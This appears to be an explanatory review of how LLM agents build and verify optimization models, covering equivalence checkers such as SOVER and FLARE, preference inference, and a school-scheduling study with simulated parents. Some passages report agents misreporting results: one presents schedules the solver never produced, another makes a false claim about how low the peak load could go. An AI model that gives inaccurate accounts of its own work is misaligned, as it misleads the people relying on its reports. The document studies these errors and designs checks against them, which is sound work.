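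These three cuts fail only with two or three cities, which hardly matters in practice, but they show how a rule can depend on an unstated assumption. When Robbins and colleagues let the language model in FLARE-NL make reasonable assumptions of its own, accuracy fell from 100% to 93.2% with Opus 5 and from 96.3% to 75.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. FLARE-NL also began accepting invalid pairs, which it hadn't done with the full prompt.

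The other two cuts are more serious. They belong to a puzzle of covering a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one hole in each row and column. One cut requires the tile immediately to the left of each hole to end in that hole's row. In a three-by-three grid with its holes on the diagonal from the top left, the tile to the left of the middle hole can extend down into the third row. The cut forbids this valid arrangement.

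The second project, by Nathan Ferchtandiker and colleagues, paired efficient and inefficient formulations of eight practical problems. Four of the pairs did not match. One, for scheduling an open-pit mine, was a deliberate relaxation. In an air traffic problem, one version gives a reward for every period a plane spends at a location, while the other gives it only on arrival.

A mismatch between formulations can change which plans are available, as in a disaster relief problem where one formulation requires a single hub to serve each region and the other lets several hubs share the work. In a small example, hub 1 is free to use but takes 2 units of time, hub 2 costs 1 and takes no time, and the weighted travel time can't exceed 1. If one hub must do all the work, it has to be hub 2, at a cost of 1. Splitting the work equally between the hubs also meets the time limit and costs 0.5. If relief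 agencies can share a region, the single-hub model excludes their best plan. If they can't, the other model produces a plan they can't carry out.

The last pair, for the World Food Program, differs only in plans that are never optimal. One version charges for all the food that suppliers ship, while the other charges only for the planned rations, so any surplus costs nothing to buy. This makes no difference to a planner who only wants the cheapest distribution, but the second version would understate the cost of keeping a reserve at a particular camp.

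### How SOVER searches for a counterexample

SOVER first uses a language model to propose how the variables and data of the two optimization models correspond. The language model can correct its proposal once. SOVER then uses Z3 for the rest of the check. Z3 is a logic solver that either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

SOVER uses Z3 to search for a point that is feasible in one model but not in the other. Examples are 20 desks and 80 bookshelves for the workshop, and any schedule with Balboa at 7:50 for the Balboa model. If Z3 proves that there is no such point, SOVER uses it to search for two feasible points that the models rank differently. The rewritten model passes if Z3 proves that no such pair exists. If Z3 can't determine whether such a point or pair exists, the result is inconclusive.

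When SOVER finds a mismatch, it produces a plan that someone can inspect. FLARE can't do this, and when it fails to find a proof, the rewriting may be wrong or the proof may just be too difficult for it to find.

On 2,178 pairs of linear models, some with whole-number variables, SOVER gave the correct verdict on 2,173 and EquivaMap on 1,935. In 243 of the pairs, as in the bookshelf example, the new model lacks constraints that had no effect at the optimum. SOVER correctly rejected 241 of these and EquivaMap 197. A language model asked directly rejected all 243, but it also rejected about 70% of the valid pairs, including 242 of the 243 valid pairs that differed by a linear change of variables.

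Bhattacharyya and Baranwal also ran 116 tests on an earlier version of FormulationBench and got 111 right. This result isn't directly comparable with FLARE's on 54 pairs. For the linear models, each pair took about 7 seconds in total, most of which went on matching the variables. Z3 took an average of 0.03 seconds of that time.

Zhu and Xu use a different kind of evidence for linear models. To prove that one region lies inside another, their software adds multiples of the first region's constraints to obtain each constraint of the second. In the workshop without the bookshelf limit, adding $x + y \le 100$ and $-x \le 0$ gives $y \le 100$. No such combination gives $y \le 70$, because the plan with 100 bookshelves and no desks satisfies the workshop's remaining constraints but violates that limit. Anyone can verify either kind of evidence with simple arithmetic.

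Some checks are too strict. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* describes ORGEval, which turns each model into a graph and tests whether the graphs have the same structure. Zhu and Xu's own version of this method rejected 51 AI-written models whose feasible sets were provably the same as the reference model's.

### What the guarantees depend on

All these tools need a correct reference model. If the reference omits a legal limit or a real option, a perfect rewrite will omit it too. In *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a logic solver to discard duplicate models, but they say that judging whether a model matches what the person described remains a challenge. For the schools, the definition of $S$ is short enough for an official to read and approve, but a hospital's staffing rules would be much harder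 to check this way.

FLARE also depends on an accurate translation into Lean, because a valid proof about the wrong model is worthless. A doctoral student in operations research checked all 109 translations in the benchmark line by line and found no errors, but the translations came from academic problems. Robbins and colleagues suggest that ordinary software could translate directly from a standard modeling language, which would remove the risk of mistranslation.

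SOVER depends on the proposed match between variables, and the school example shows how it could accept a wrong one. Swapping the names of Everett and Galileo leaves $S$ unchanged, since each school can start at any of the three times. Both schools currently start at 8:00, so the swap doesn't affect the average change either. If average change were the whole objective, a mapping that confused the two schools would pass both of SOVER's tests, and the agent could then report Galileo's start time as Everett's. Including peak load in the objective would expose the error, because Galileo has far more students. It's safer to match schools by name than to let the tool search for a mapping that passes the tests.

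Auxiliary variables are also a problem, because SOVER's exact guarantee covers them only if they don't appear in the objective. The school model minimizes the peak variable $\ell$, so the comparison would have to use the true maximum of the three groups instead. Zhu and Xu tried their projection test on optimization models that three language models wrote for 173 problems, each described in two ways. The test was inconclusive in all 1,038 cases, partly because it covers only a narrow class of models.

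Size is another limit. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that the logic solver's running time can grow exponentially on industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables. Even on Zhu and Xu's benchmark problems, between 35 and 70 of each language model's 346 cases reached the two-minute time limit. SOVER also fixes the number of schools or cities before it starts, so its result applies only to that size. This restriction matters less to an agent helping one district with ten known schools than to a company selling the same model to many districts.

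### Choosing a test for someone with other priorities

If the objective contains everything a person cares about, preserving the optimum is enough. The Ortega parent's utility wasn't in the agent's objective, and the utilities of most people who use such an agent won't be either. For them, the projection of the model has to equal $S$, and each variable has to keep its real-world meaning.

This test suits a conversation because its result still holds after the agent adds a preference constraint. If two models contain the same schedules and rank them the same way, adding the same constraint to both leaves them with the same best schedules. The weaker definitions don't guarantee this. If someone asks for Balboa at 7:50, the Balboa model will contain no schedule that fits, even though one exists.

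The test is still needed even with both measures in the objective. In the default schedule, moving only Ortega to 8:40 ties with moving only McCoppin to 8:40 on both measures. The mapping conditions would therefore allow a model that omits the Ortega version, which is worth 0.542 to the Ortega parent, and keeps the McCoppin version, which is worth 0.416.

The agent should also check peak load and average change separately for each schedule, not just their weighted sum. If the current weight on average change is zero, a model with a faulty formula for it will rank every schedule correctly until somebody asks for less disruption.

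For ten schools, an agent can do all this without Lean or Z3. It removes the preference constraints and uses the solver to find the smallest and largest number of start times that the model allows each school. If all 20 numbers are 1, every point in the model is a real schedule. In the McCoppin model, the smallest number for McCoppin would be 0. The agent then checks that the model accepts each of the 59,049 schedules in $S$ and gives it the right peak and average change.

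That last step would be impossible for the district's full set of 133 schools, because they have $3^{133}$ possible schedules. Instead, the agent would need to use a logic solver to search for a missing schedule, or give a general proof that includes the round trip.

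## Why the choice must be made among the original decisions

Checking that a model's projection equals $S$ takes more work than comparing optimal values, and an agent that skips the check will often give good advice anyway. There are still four reasons to treat the members of $S$, rather than the points of the model, as the options. They concern what people value, how often a model repeats a decision, what choices reveal about preferences, and how to compare agents. All four assume that each decision has one fixed value to the person choosing, which may not be true of real people.

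### Value

The argument from value has two premises:

1. The utility function $U$ assigns a number to each decision in $S$ and to nothing else.
2. Two extensions of a decision are the same course of action. They differ only in numbers that the agent added for its own calculations.

The first premise implies that a model point that projects outside $S$ has no value to the person, and the second implies that two extensions of the same decision can't differ in value.

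The model that let McCoppin go without a start time allowed schedules outside $S$. Because the default schedule omits McCoppin, whether it meets the Ortega parent's limit depends on the formula for the average change. The parent's utility would be 0.416 or zero depending on a line of code the parent never saw.

People care about the peak load $\ell(s)$, which the schedule $s$ determines, rather than the auxiliary variable $\ell$ that represents it in the school model. If the solver raises the variable $\ell$ from 2,565 to 5,857 without changing the start times, no student gets on a different bus. To change the true peak, the district has to move a school to a different start time, which is a different decision.

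This reply works only for quantities that the decision determines. Suppose the agent adds variables for bus routes to estimate costs. Two sets of routes can serve the same start times, but one may keep a four-year-old on a bus for an hour, and a parent may care a lot about that difference. In that case the routes aren't auxiliary, and the people with authority over $S$ should add them to it.

The first premise is partly a matter of definition, because the Ortega parent can't get a 9:20 start by choosing it, even though the parent would presumably value one too.

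Neither premise stops an agent from searching in the larger model. If $\text{proj}(F) = S$, then

$$\max_{(x,w) \in F} U(x) = \max_{x \in S} U(x),$$

so an agent that knew $U$ could maximize it over either set and get the same result. But agents don't know $U$, and some of the methods for coping with that depend on how many points the model contains.

### Counting

In the Ortega conversation, the parent asked to see a couple of options with a smaller peak. The agent offered the same schedule twice, as "Option 1", which it had found under a 16-minute limit on the average change, and as "Option 2", which it had found under a 20-minute limit.

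Repetition of this kind matters if a rule for predicting or making choices treats every item on the list as a separate option. The best-known such rule comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed it in 1959. Each option $s$ has a positive value $v(s)$, and the probability of choosing it from a set $A$ is

$$P(s \mid A) = \frac{v(s)}{\sum_{t \in A} v(t)}.$$

The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's rule mishandles near-copies. His example used two recordings of a Beethoven symphony, but the usual version now has a red bus and a blue bus. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a version with two buses and a train, in which someone is equally likely to pick either item from any pair. Under Luce's rule, all three must then have the same value, so the train's share falls from a half to a third when both buses are available.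 But a person who doesn't care about a bus's color would still take the train about half the time.

A model can contain thousands of feasible points that represent the same decision. Suppose the agent restricts $\ell$ to whole numbers up to 5,857, the number of students in all ten schools. A schedule with the lowest true peak, 1,987, then has 5,857 − 1,987 + 1 = 3,871 extensions, and the default schedule, with a peak of 2,565, has 3,293. A schedule that starts every school at the same time has only one. If the agent draws a feasible point at random, it is about 18% more likely to get a particular schedule with the lowest peak than to get the default.

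Most people would like a lower peak, but the Ortega parent prefers the default, valuing it at 0.416 and the lowest-peak schedule listed earlier at 0.332. With $v(s) = e^{U(s)}$, a common choice, Luce's rule gives the default a 52% chance when applied to the two schedules. When applied to their extensions, it gives the default only 48%, so the model would predict that the parent leans toward the lowest-peak schedule.

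The bias does not always favor low peaks, either. If the ten change variables are also whole numbers, and each can be as large as 100 minutes, the default has 2.8 times as many extensions as the lowest-peak schedule. In the model the agent starts with, every schedule has infinitely many extensions, so there is no uniform way to draw one. The number of extensions depends on how somebody wrote the model, not on what the parent wants.

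The argument applies when an agent samples schedules to show a range of possibilities, reports what a typical schedule looks like, or predicts what someone will accept. It doesn't apply to ordinary optimization, because a solver that returns one optimum doesn't count extensions.

Robot designers ran into the same problem. Many robots learn what people want by assuming that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to $e^R$, where $R$ is the path's reward. This is Luce's rule, which roboticists call the Boltzmann model. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) consider two equally good ways around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two routes very similar to the one on the right cuts the predicted chance of going left from 50% to 25%.

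An online experiment tested this prediction with 77 people, who each saw one of two sets of routes. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. With one on the left and three on the right, 41% went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23%. The larger set was shown to 37 people, a sample large enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but too small to show whether the extra routes had any effect.

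Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths available:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} \text{sim}(\xi, \xi')}.$$

We can apply this to the school model by setting the similarity to 1 for two extensions of the same schedule and 0 otherwise. A schedule with $n$ extensions then contributes $n$ terms of $e^{U}/n$, which add up to $e^{U}$. Luce's rule on $S$ also gives $e^{U}$, so choosing among the original decisions removes the bias without any correction.

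The counting problem also affects what a robot learns from people. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then inferred each person's preferences by comparing the demonstrated path with a random sample of alternatives. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the preferences inferred with the Boltzmann model varied more from sample to sample than those inferred with LESS, at least for samples of up to 100 paths. But when all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The experiment couldn't show which model was more accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

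A more serious difficulty with the argument from counting is that $S$ may contain duplicates too. Gul and colleagues point out that what counts as a duplicate depends on the person. Two buses of different colors are duplicates only for someone who ignores color. In their rule, a person first picks an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it. If the person picks "bus" 60% of the time, three buses get 20% each and the train keeps its 40%.

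The Ortega parent's utility depends only on Ortega's start time and on whether a schedule meets the two district-wide limits, so the 59,049 schedules fall into nine groups by these criteria. One group contains only the schedule the parent accepted, while others contain thousands. Luce's rule on $S$ would favor the large groups for no good reason.

So moving to $S$ removes only the duplicates that the agent created. The remaining duplicates are schedules that differ in ways that matter to somebody, such as the families at Muir, and their number doesn't change when the agent rewrites its model. Anyone who has learned what the parent cares about can group those schedules by it to predict the parent's choice.

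### Inference

When someone accepts a schedule, the agent can treat the choice as evidence about $U$. Inverse optimization formalizes this by looking for an objective under which the observed decisions would have been optimal. Finding such an objective is informative only if other decisions would not have been optimal under it.

Wang, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies*, prove a result that shows how easily this condition fails. They design controllers for systems such as fleets of self-driving taxis and use a few expert decisions to learn part of the controller's objective. The original cost of an action $u$ is a weighted sum, $c^\top u$. To this they add $K$ terms that are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line:

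$$\min_u \ c^\top u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{\theta_k^\top u - \nu_k,\ 0\}.$$

Each maximum needs an auxiliary variable, so a model with $n$ variables grows to $n + K$. Without the added terms, an expert's action may not be optimal under any goal the rest of the system could set. Wang and colleagues state that adding them allows any set of expert decisions to become optimal in the larger space.

Their proof focuses on a single added term. They adjust the new constraint until all the expert decisions lie on one flat face of the enlarged region, then tilt that face until it is parallel to the objective, so that every point on it has the same cost. If the decisions lie on a smaller face, such as an edge, they give the condition for making it parallel instead, and illustrate this with two original variables.

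The simplest case needs no geometry. Let $M$ be the highest original cost among the expert decisions, and choose $\theta = -c$ and $\nu = -M$. The objective becomes

$$c^\top u + \max\{M - c^\top u,\ 0\} = \max\{c^\top u,\ M\}.$$

Every action that originally cost $M$ or less now ties for best, including all the expert decisions.

The same construction works for the schools. If an agent assumes the Ortega parent wants only the smallest average change, the parent's final choice is evidence against that assumption, because its average change is 11.5 minutes and the default's is 8.5. The agent can make the choice optimal by adding a variable $t$ and minimizing the average change plus $t$, where $t$ must be at least zero and at least 11.5 minus the average change. But 13 other schedules are then optimal too, including one that starts 4,257 of the 5,857 students at 7:50 and is worth 0.416 to the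 parent, compared with 0.748 for the parent's choice. If the agent replaces 11.5 with 83.5 minutes, the largest average change in $S$, all 59,049 schedules tie, and no choice the parent could make would count against the model.

The result requires a linear original cost and a feasible region with flat sides. It also requires that whoever fits the model can set the slope and threshold after seeing the decisions, and that a decision counts as optimal even if it ties with many others.

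Wang and colleagues acknowledge the ties and cite a measure of them, forward instability, which is the largest distance between the expert data and any solution that is optimal under the learned objective. To reduce it, they add a small multiple of $\|u\|^2$ to the cost, which leaves only one optimum, and penalize large values of $\theta$. They also judge the controller by its performance rather than its fit. In a simulated taxi fleet, its reward was 35,019, compared with 33,406 for the same system without the learned terms and 35,725 for the much slower method that had supplied the expert decisions. Being able to fit any expert data is useful for building a controller, but it is a reason for caution when trying to find out what somebody wants.

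Anyone who infers preferences has to restrict $U$ as well as fix $S$, because a utility function that gives every schedule in $S$ the same value makes every choice optimal, even without auxiliary variables. But auxiliary variables can make such a restriction meaningless. Requiring the objective to be a multiple of the average change is a strong claim about schedules, and the parent's choice contradicts it. If the objective only has to be linear and the agent can keep adding variables, very little is ruled out, since even a function that is flat and then slopes can be written as a linear objective in a large enough model.

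An agent that learns from a person's choices should therefore settle which decisions were available and what kinds of utility function it will consider before it looks at those choices. It can still use auxiliary variables for quantities like the true peak, which the schedule determines. It should also keep track of what the person has seen. The Ortega parent's final choice is evidence about a handful of schedules, but it gives little information about the tens of thousands that the agent never showed.

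### Comparison

Agents that build different models need a common scale. Two agents could both propose the default schedule but report different objective values. One could report 34.15 because it measures the peak in hundreds of students, and the other 2,573.5 because it counts students individually. An agent that left out McCoppin could report a peak of 1,909 and appear to beat every agent that left nothing out.

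To compare agents' results fairly, each result must correspond to a decision in the same set $S$, and one utility function must score all of those decisions. Drossman and colleagues meet both requirements by dividing a schedule's utility by the maximum utility over $S$. This score depends only on the schedule, the stakeholder and $S$, so a given schedule gets the same score whether the agent wrote its own Python or used the four preset functions.

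A common $S$ puts inventive agents at a disadvantage. An agent that persuaded the district to allow 9:20 for Ortega might help the parent more than any schedule in $S$ could, but this ratio would give it no credit. Asking people how satisfied they are would require no list of options, but an agent could then earn a high rating for a schedule that the district can't run. It's better to add the new option to $S$ once the district has agreed to it, and then rescore every agent on the larger set. The inventive agent then gets credit for its schedule, though rewarding the idea itself would require a separate measure.

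### What the Ortega parent learned

All four arguments treat $U$ as fixed, yet the simulated Ortega parent moved from an early start to the latest one, which looks like a change of mind. The table shows the schedules in the order they came up.

| What the parent had asked for | Ortega | Average change (minutes) | Peak load | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the default) | 9:30 | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
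| The earliest start | 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| The middle start | 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| A smaller peak, with a little more change elsewhere | 8:40 | 14.5 | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| Less change and a smaller peak together | 9:30 | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The parent chose 7:50 from the two earlier times, but added that 8:40 was worth a look if 7:50 complicated things for everyone else. The parent liked the 7:50 schedule for Ortega, but felt the average change was "kinda high". The agent reported that it couldn't get the average below 12 minutes with Ortega at 7:50 and suggested 8:40.

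The parent agreed and liked the smaller average change in the new schedule, but this compromise scored slightly worse on the parent's utility table than the schedule before it. The parent then noticed how many students would start at the same time. The agent couldn't reduce that number without more disruption or a different time for Ortega. When the parent allowed a little more disruption, the agent returned the schedule it labeled as two options, which was the worst of the conversation for this parent. Finally, the parent asked for improvement on both district-wide measures, "even if Ortega wasn't quite at 7:50", and the agent found the schedule worth 0.748.

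That last schedule is the same as the agent's first proposal, except that Ortega starts at 9:30 instead of 7:50. Moving this one school back cut the total change by 80 minutes without affecting the peak, since the largest group starts at 8:40. The parent lost 0.252 by giving up Ortega's early start and gained 0.416 from the smaller average change. The agent could have offered this trade four turns earlier, as soon as the parent complained about disruption.

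The simulated parent's utility table did not change. Under its original instructions, the parent might accept a later start if an early one significantly affected the rest of the district. The parent learned which combinations of start time, disruption and peak load were possible. Drossman and colleagues call this kind of process preference discovery, but in this conversation the parent discovered consequences rather than preferences.

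The simulation couldn't have shown a real change of mind. The parent was given the maximum of 0.748 and instructed not to finish before reaching it, even if the agent described a schedule as "balanced" or "ideal". A real parent has no such number, and one with the same transcript could have learned about consequences, developed new priorities or just become tired of asking. Nobody could tell which from the transcript alone.

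### Preferences that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that what people prefer can depend on what else is available and on who does the choosing. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. The guest may also avoid the most comfortable chair at a party, but be delighted to sit in it if the host insists. Everett's principal might welcome a late start that the district assigned to the school, but be reluctant to claim it at the expense of other schools.

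One way to handle such cases is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" then become different decisions, and each can have a fixed value. For the principal, a decision would include the schedule and who picked it. This is reasonable if the principal can name the difference in advance. But if an analyst keeps splitting options until every choice makes sense, the descriptions will fit any choices, as the objectives with too many added terms did.

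If the value of a schedule $s$ depends on the full set of options $S$, written $U(s, S)$, that is another reason to keep $S$ fixed. With $S$ fixed, each schedule has one value, however the agent rewrites the model. If the agent could treat each new model as defining the set of options, every added constraint could change the schedules' values.

The harder case is when the short list itself affects what people choose. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people are often more likely to choose an option when it falls between two extremes. The Ortega parent called 8:40 "that middle option", and a real parent might have chosen it only because it was in the middle. An agent can leave $S$ unchanged and still influence the result through the schedules it chooses to show, which none of the four arguments prevents.

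### Preferences that form during the conversation

Some psychologists go further and argue that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks for one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence in 1971. In one of their pairs of bets, the first had a 99% chance of winning $4 (and otherwise losing $1), and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 (and otherwise losing $2), so their average payoffs were almost the same. When choosing between bets like these, many people took the safer one but then put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had already had settled preferences, both methods should have given the same order. Slovic later used the term "construction of preference" for the idea that people form preferences when asked.

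People can also be inconsistent when the question stays the same. Gul and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which 11 of 12 participants chose differently when they saw the same set of options again.

The arguments from value and counting mostly hold despite this. They assume that a decision has one value at the moment of choice and that extensions of the same decision share that value. A parent whose priorities are still forming has no more reason than anyone else to care about a loose value of $\ell$.

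The other two arguments are weakened more. If the parent's priorities change between the second turn and the seventh, an agent that fits one utility function to all the replies will describe neither the earlier nor the later priorities correctly. Computing a score that divides by the maximum of $U$ over $S$ also requires choosing whether to use the parent's $U$ from the start, the one from the end, or one that the parent would still endorse a month later. A common $S$ makes the schedules comparable, but it can't determine which $U$ to use.

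With a real parent, the agent could at least check by showing the main schedules again a few days later, in a different order and without the labels from the first conversation. If the parent still put the 9:30 schedule first, that would be some evidence that the first conversation had uncovered a stable preference. If the parent went back to 7:50, the district would know not to treat the earlier acceptance as final.

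## What experiments show about agents that build models for people

The Ortega parent's conversation is one of 3,488 that Drossman and colleagues generated to compare designs for optimization agents. It ended with the best schedule in $S$, but many of the others didn't. The study shows that an agent's design has a large effect on how well it serves people. It provides less evidence about how often agents go outside $S$, which newer benchmarks test more directly.

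### The simulated stakeholders

The study has 109 utility functions, each for a person attached to a single school. Like the Ortega parent's, each function has three parts: the school's start time, a threshold for the average change and a threshold for the peak load.

Drossman and colleagues derived each stakeholder's preferences from a schedule. They fixed one school at each of the three times in turn and collected the schedules in which neither district-wide measure could improve without worsening the other. This gave roughly 20 candidates per school. For each candidate, they searched for weights and thresholds that made it the single best schedule in $S$, and dropped it if the search failed. As a result, the stakeholders want different things, and each reaches the maximum with only one of the 59,049 schedules.

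Half of the simulated stakeholders spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half spoke precisely ("keep the student load below 2,100"). Within each group, half received binary feedback on each schedule, which told them only whether it was the best possible. The others received rich feedback, which gave the schedule's utility and listed the wishes it satisfied. The 109 utility functions therefore produced $109 \times 2 \times 2 = 436$ stakeholders, and each talked to eight agents. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for both sides of the conversation, and all of them together cost $800.

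### How scoring stays inside the decision space

A schedule's score is its share of the maximum utility, $U(s) / \max_{s' \in S} U(s')$, and the success rate is the share of conversations that reach a score of 1. The scoring function accepts only complete schedules with permitted times, so an agent can't earn points with a schedule outside $S$.

A conversation ends when the function returns the maximum, when the stakeholder is satisfied or sees no way forward, or after 20 turns. The recorded score is that of the best schedule found, even if it wasn't the last. If the Ortega parent had given up after seeing the schedule worth 0.126, the conversation would still have scored 0.78, because an earlier proposal was worth 0.584.

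### Four designs

The four designs differ in how much structure they give the language model.

| Design | Success rate | Average score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free code, no prompt | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.84 |
| Code with a prompt | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.31 |
| Code with a prompt and readable solver output | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.10 |
| Fixed tools with a prompt and readable solver output | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.52 |

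The default schedule alone would have a success rate of 8.3% and an average score of 0.56.

The first design imitates a stakeholder taking a problem to a general-purpose chatbot. The agent knows nothing about the district, so the stakeholder has to explain the whole problem, and the agent is free to write any Python code. The second design adds a prompt that describes the schools and provides a base model. It also switches to Julia and uses a separate program to load the data and run the solver, so the rise of almost 19 percentage points can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

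Without a prompt, the agent often didn't build an optimization model and instead tried schedules one at a time. That works passably with ten schools but would be hopeless with 133. Trying schedules directly may have kept the least structured agent inside $S$ more reliably than the agents that edited a model, since any complete schedule with standard times belongs to $S$.

The stakeholder also made a large difference. The agent with fixed tools succeeded with 44.0% of the vague stakeholders who had binary feedback and 76.1% of the precise ones who had rich feedback. That gap is three times the gap between fixed tools and the best code-writing design.

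### When a correct model produces the wrong schedule

A solver returns values of variables, so in the second design the agent has to work out that $x_{3,2} = 1$ means McCoppin starts at 8:40. Drossman and colleagues found that the agent sometimes misread the values and presented a plausible schedule that the solver had never produced. In the third design, a script translates the values, which prevents this error.

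Suppose the solver finds the schedule that the Ortega parent eventually accepted, but the agent mixes up school 6 (Galileo) and school 7 (Everett). The table compares the two schedules.

| | Solver's schedule | Schedule the parent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo starts | 8:40 | 7:50 |
| Everett starts | 7:50 | 8:40 |
| Average change (minutes) | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Peak load | 2,453 | 3,082 |
| $U$ for the Ortega parent | 0.748 | 0.416 |

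Both schedules are in $S$, so checking for membership wouldn't reveal the mistake. The average change doesn't reveal it either, because both schools currently start at 8:00. If the agent reports the solver's peak of 2,453 alongside the wrong schedule, a parent with rich feedback learns that the peak is too high and asks for a lower one. The agent then tightens a limit that its own solution already meets. Recalculating the peak from the displayed schedule would expose the mismatch.

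Translating the output raised the success rate by only 4.6 percentage points. But it takes little effort, and a district that published the wrong schedule would have 629 more students starting at its busiest time than planned.

### Why the four tools can't break the one-time rule

The most structured agent can't write code and can change the model only through four functions. Two of them, fixing or forbidding a start time and capping a measure, can exclude schedules. A third changes a weight, which affects only how the solver ranks schedules, and the fourth removes a constraint, which brings excluded schedules back.

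None of these functions can add a variable, add a start time or let a school go without a start time. The model's projection is therefore $S$ or a subset of it, whatever calls the agent makes. If the agent forbids all three times for a school, the solver reports that no schedule exists, so the mistake is at least visible. The agent can still reach every schedule in $S$, since it can fix all ten start times.

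The guarantee depends on which constraints the agent's removal function can delete. The agent's prompt lists the one-time rule among the model's named constraints, so a function that removed any constraint by name could delete that rule. Drossman and colleagues describe the function as a way to undo earlier changes, and it has to be limited to that.

The guarantee also covers only membership in $S$. The agent with tools still missed the best schedule in 35% of conversations, and this agent made the false claim to the Ortega parent about how low the peak could go.

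### What the tools can't express

A parent with one child at Muir and another at Ortega might want both schools to start at the same time, whatever that time is. An agent that writes code can add

$$x_{\text{Muir},\,t} = x_{\text{Ortega},\,t} \quad \text{for every start time } t,$$

which keeps 19,683 schedules. The agent with tools has no way to state this. It can fix both schools at 7:50, then at 8:40, then at 9:30, and compare the three results. That works for two schools, but "no more than three schools should move by over 20 minutes" would take far more attempts.

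The designer could add a function for each common request and check each function once. Unforeseen requests would still be a problem, and handling them is a major reason to use a language model instead of a spreadsheet with checkboxes.

Another approach is to let an agent rewrite the model freely and check each answer the rewritten model returns. Voboril and Szeider (2026), in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, did this for 15 standard and new optimization problems. Their agent receives a working model and three small sets of data, and tries to write a version that finds better solutions in the same time. To test a new version, a program fixes the original model's decision variables at the values in the new version's solution, then solves the original model. The new version fails if the original has no feasible solution with those values.

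In 1,500 comparisons on separate test data, the new models never returned a solution that broke the original constraints, and in 68.5% they found a better solution than the original models did. The agent had already repaired or discarded the versions that failed on the training data, so these results don't show that the language model wrote correct versions at the first attempt.

For the schools, this check would reject a schedule that left McCoppin without a start time. But it wouldn't detect that a model had excluded valid schedules, because every schedule the model returned would still be valid. Voboril and Szeider even encourage the agent to break symmetries, which deliberately removes some valid schedules.

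A mixed design seems best for a conversation. The agent would use fixed tools for ordinary requests and code for unusual ones, and a separate program would check every schedule before anyone sees it. The agent would need a stronger check whenever it used code and told someone that a request was impossible, because that person couldn't tell whether no schedule existed or the code had missed one.

### What a conversation adds

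Drossman and colleagues also tested the agent with tools on a single exchange, in which the stakeholder sends one message and the agent replies once. The success rate fell from 65.1% to 16.7%. In another version, stakeholders were to share everything at once, in case they had been holding something back for later turns, but the rate rose only to 26.3%.

Sharing everything helped in some cases. A simulated transportation coordinator first asked whether Muir could start earlier, without saying what peak load would be acceptable, and received a schedule that scored 0.80. When the same coordinator mentioned wanting a peak under 2,050, the agent found the best schedule immediately.

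The comparison somewhat favors conversation. A conversation usually produces several schedules and is scored on the best one, while a single exchange produces only one. The stakeholders also have an exact test of whether they have reached their maximum, which real people lack. A fairer test would let the one-exchange agent return half a dozen schedules and score the best. Because a large gap remained even when stakeholders shared everything, conversation would probably still do better, but by less.

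The advantage of structure narrowed as language models improved, though not steadily.

| Language model | Fixed tools | Free code, no prompt | Solver calls per conversation, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.4% | 11.0% | 4.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% | 6.23 |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% | 13.35 |

The agent with tools made twice as many solver calls with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.1 but did no better. Drossman and colleagues suggest that the prompt and tools they had developed for GPT-4.1 needed retuning. The free-code agent improved because GPT-5 searched more systematically, although it still tended to search by hand instead of using a solver.

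### What these scores can't settle

The table compares only the most and least structured designs across language models. Those two designs differ in how freely the agent can edit the model, but also in their prompts, programming languages and solver output. The closest test of tools against code gives both agents a prompt and readable output, but it is available only for GPT-4.1. The agent with tools succeeded in 284 conversations and the agent with code in 239.

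The scores don't show how many of those 45 conversations the code-writing agent lost by leaving $S$. A low score can also mean that the agent misunderstood the stakeholder, that its code had an ordinary bug or that the stakeholder stopped too early. An agent that left $S$ and returned a turn later could still score 1. Drossman and colleagues call formulation errors like the one with McCoppin "a consistent pattern" in code-writing agents, but they don't report how often such errors occurred.

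Since the researchers released their conversations, someone could measure departures directly by going through the code turn by turn and recording whether each version of the model allowed exactly the decisions in $S$ that satisfy the deliberate preference constraints.

Another limitation is that the simulated stakeholders all have fixed preferences about the same three features of a schedule. The experiment also covers only one scheduling problem, which has ten schools and one hard rule. A hospital rota has many hard rules that interact, so an agent has more ways to break one. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent ones write much better code.

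### Newer agents on real projects

In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 31 tasks in ten industries from commissioned projects worth $3.68 million, for which clients had already accepted solutions from human experts. The agent receives the client's original requirements and data, with identifying details removed. It can question a simulated client while it works, and it must deliver actual decisions. A hidden program then checks those decisions against the client's hard constraints. A task counts as feasible only if the decisions pass for every set of test data.

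The researchers ran 11 language models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, five times on each task. The table shows the highest and lowest feasibility rates and three in between. Quality is the objective value relative to the expert's, counting only feasible deliveries.

| Language model | Feasible | Quality when feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% |
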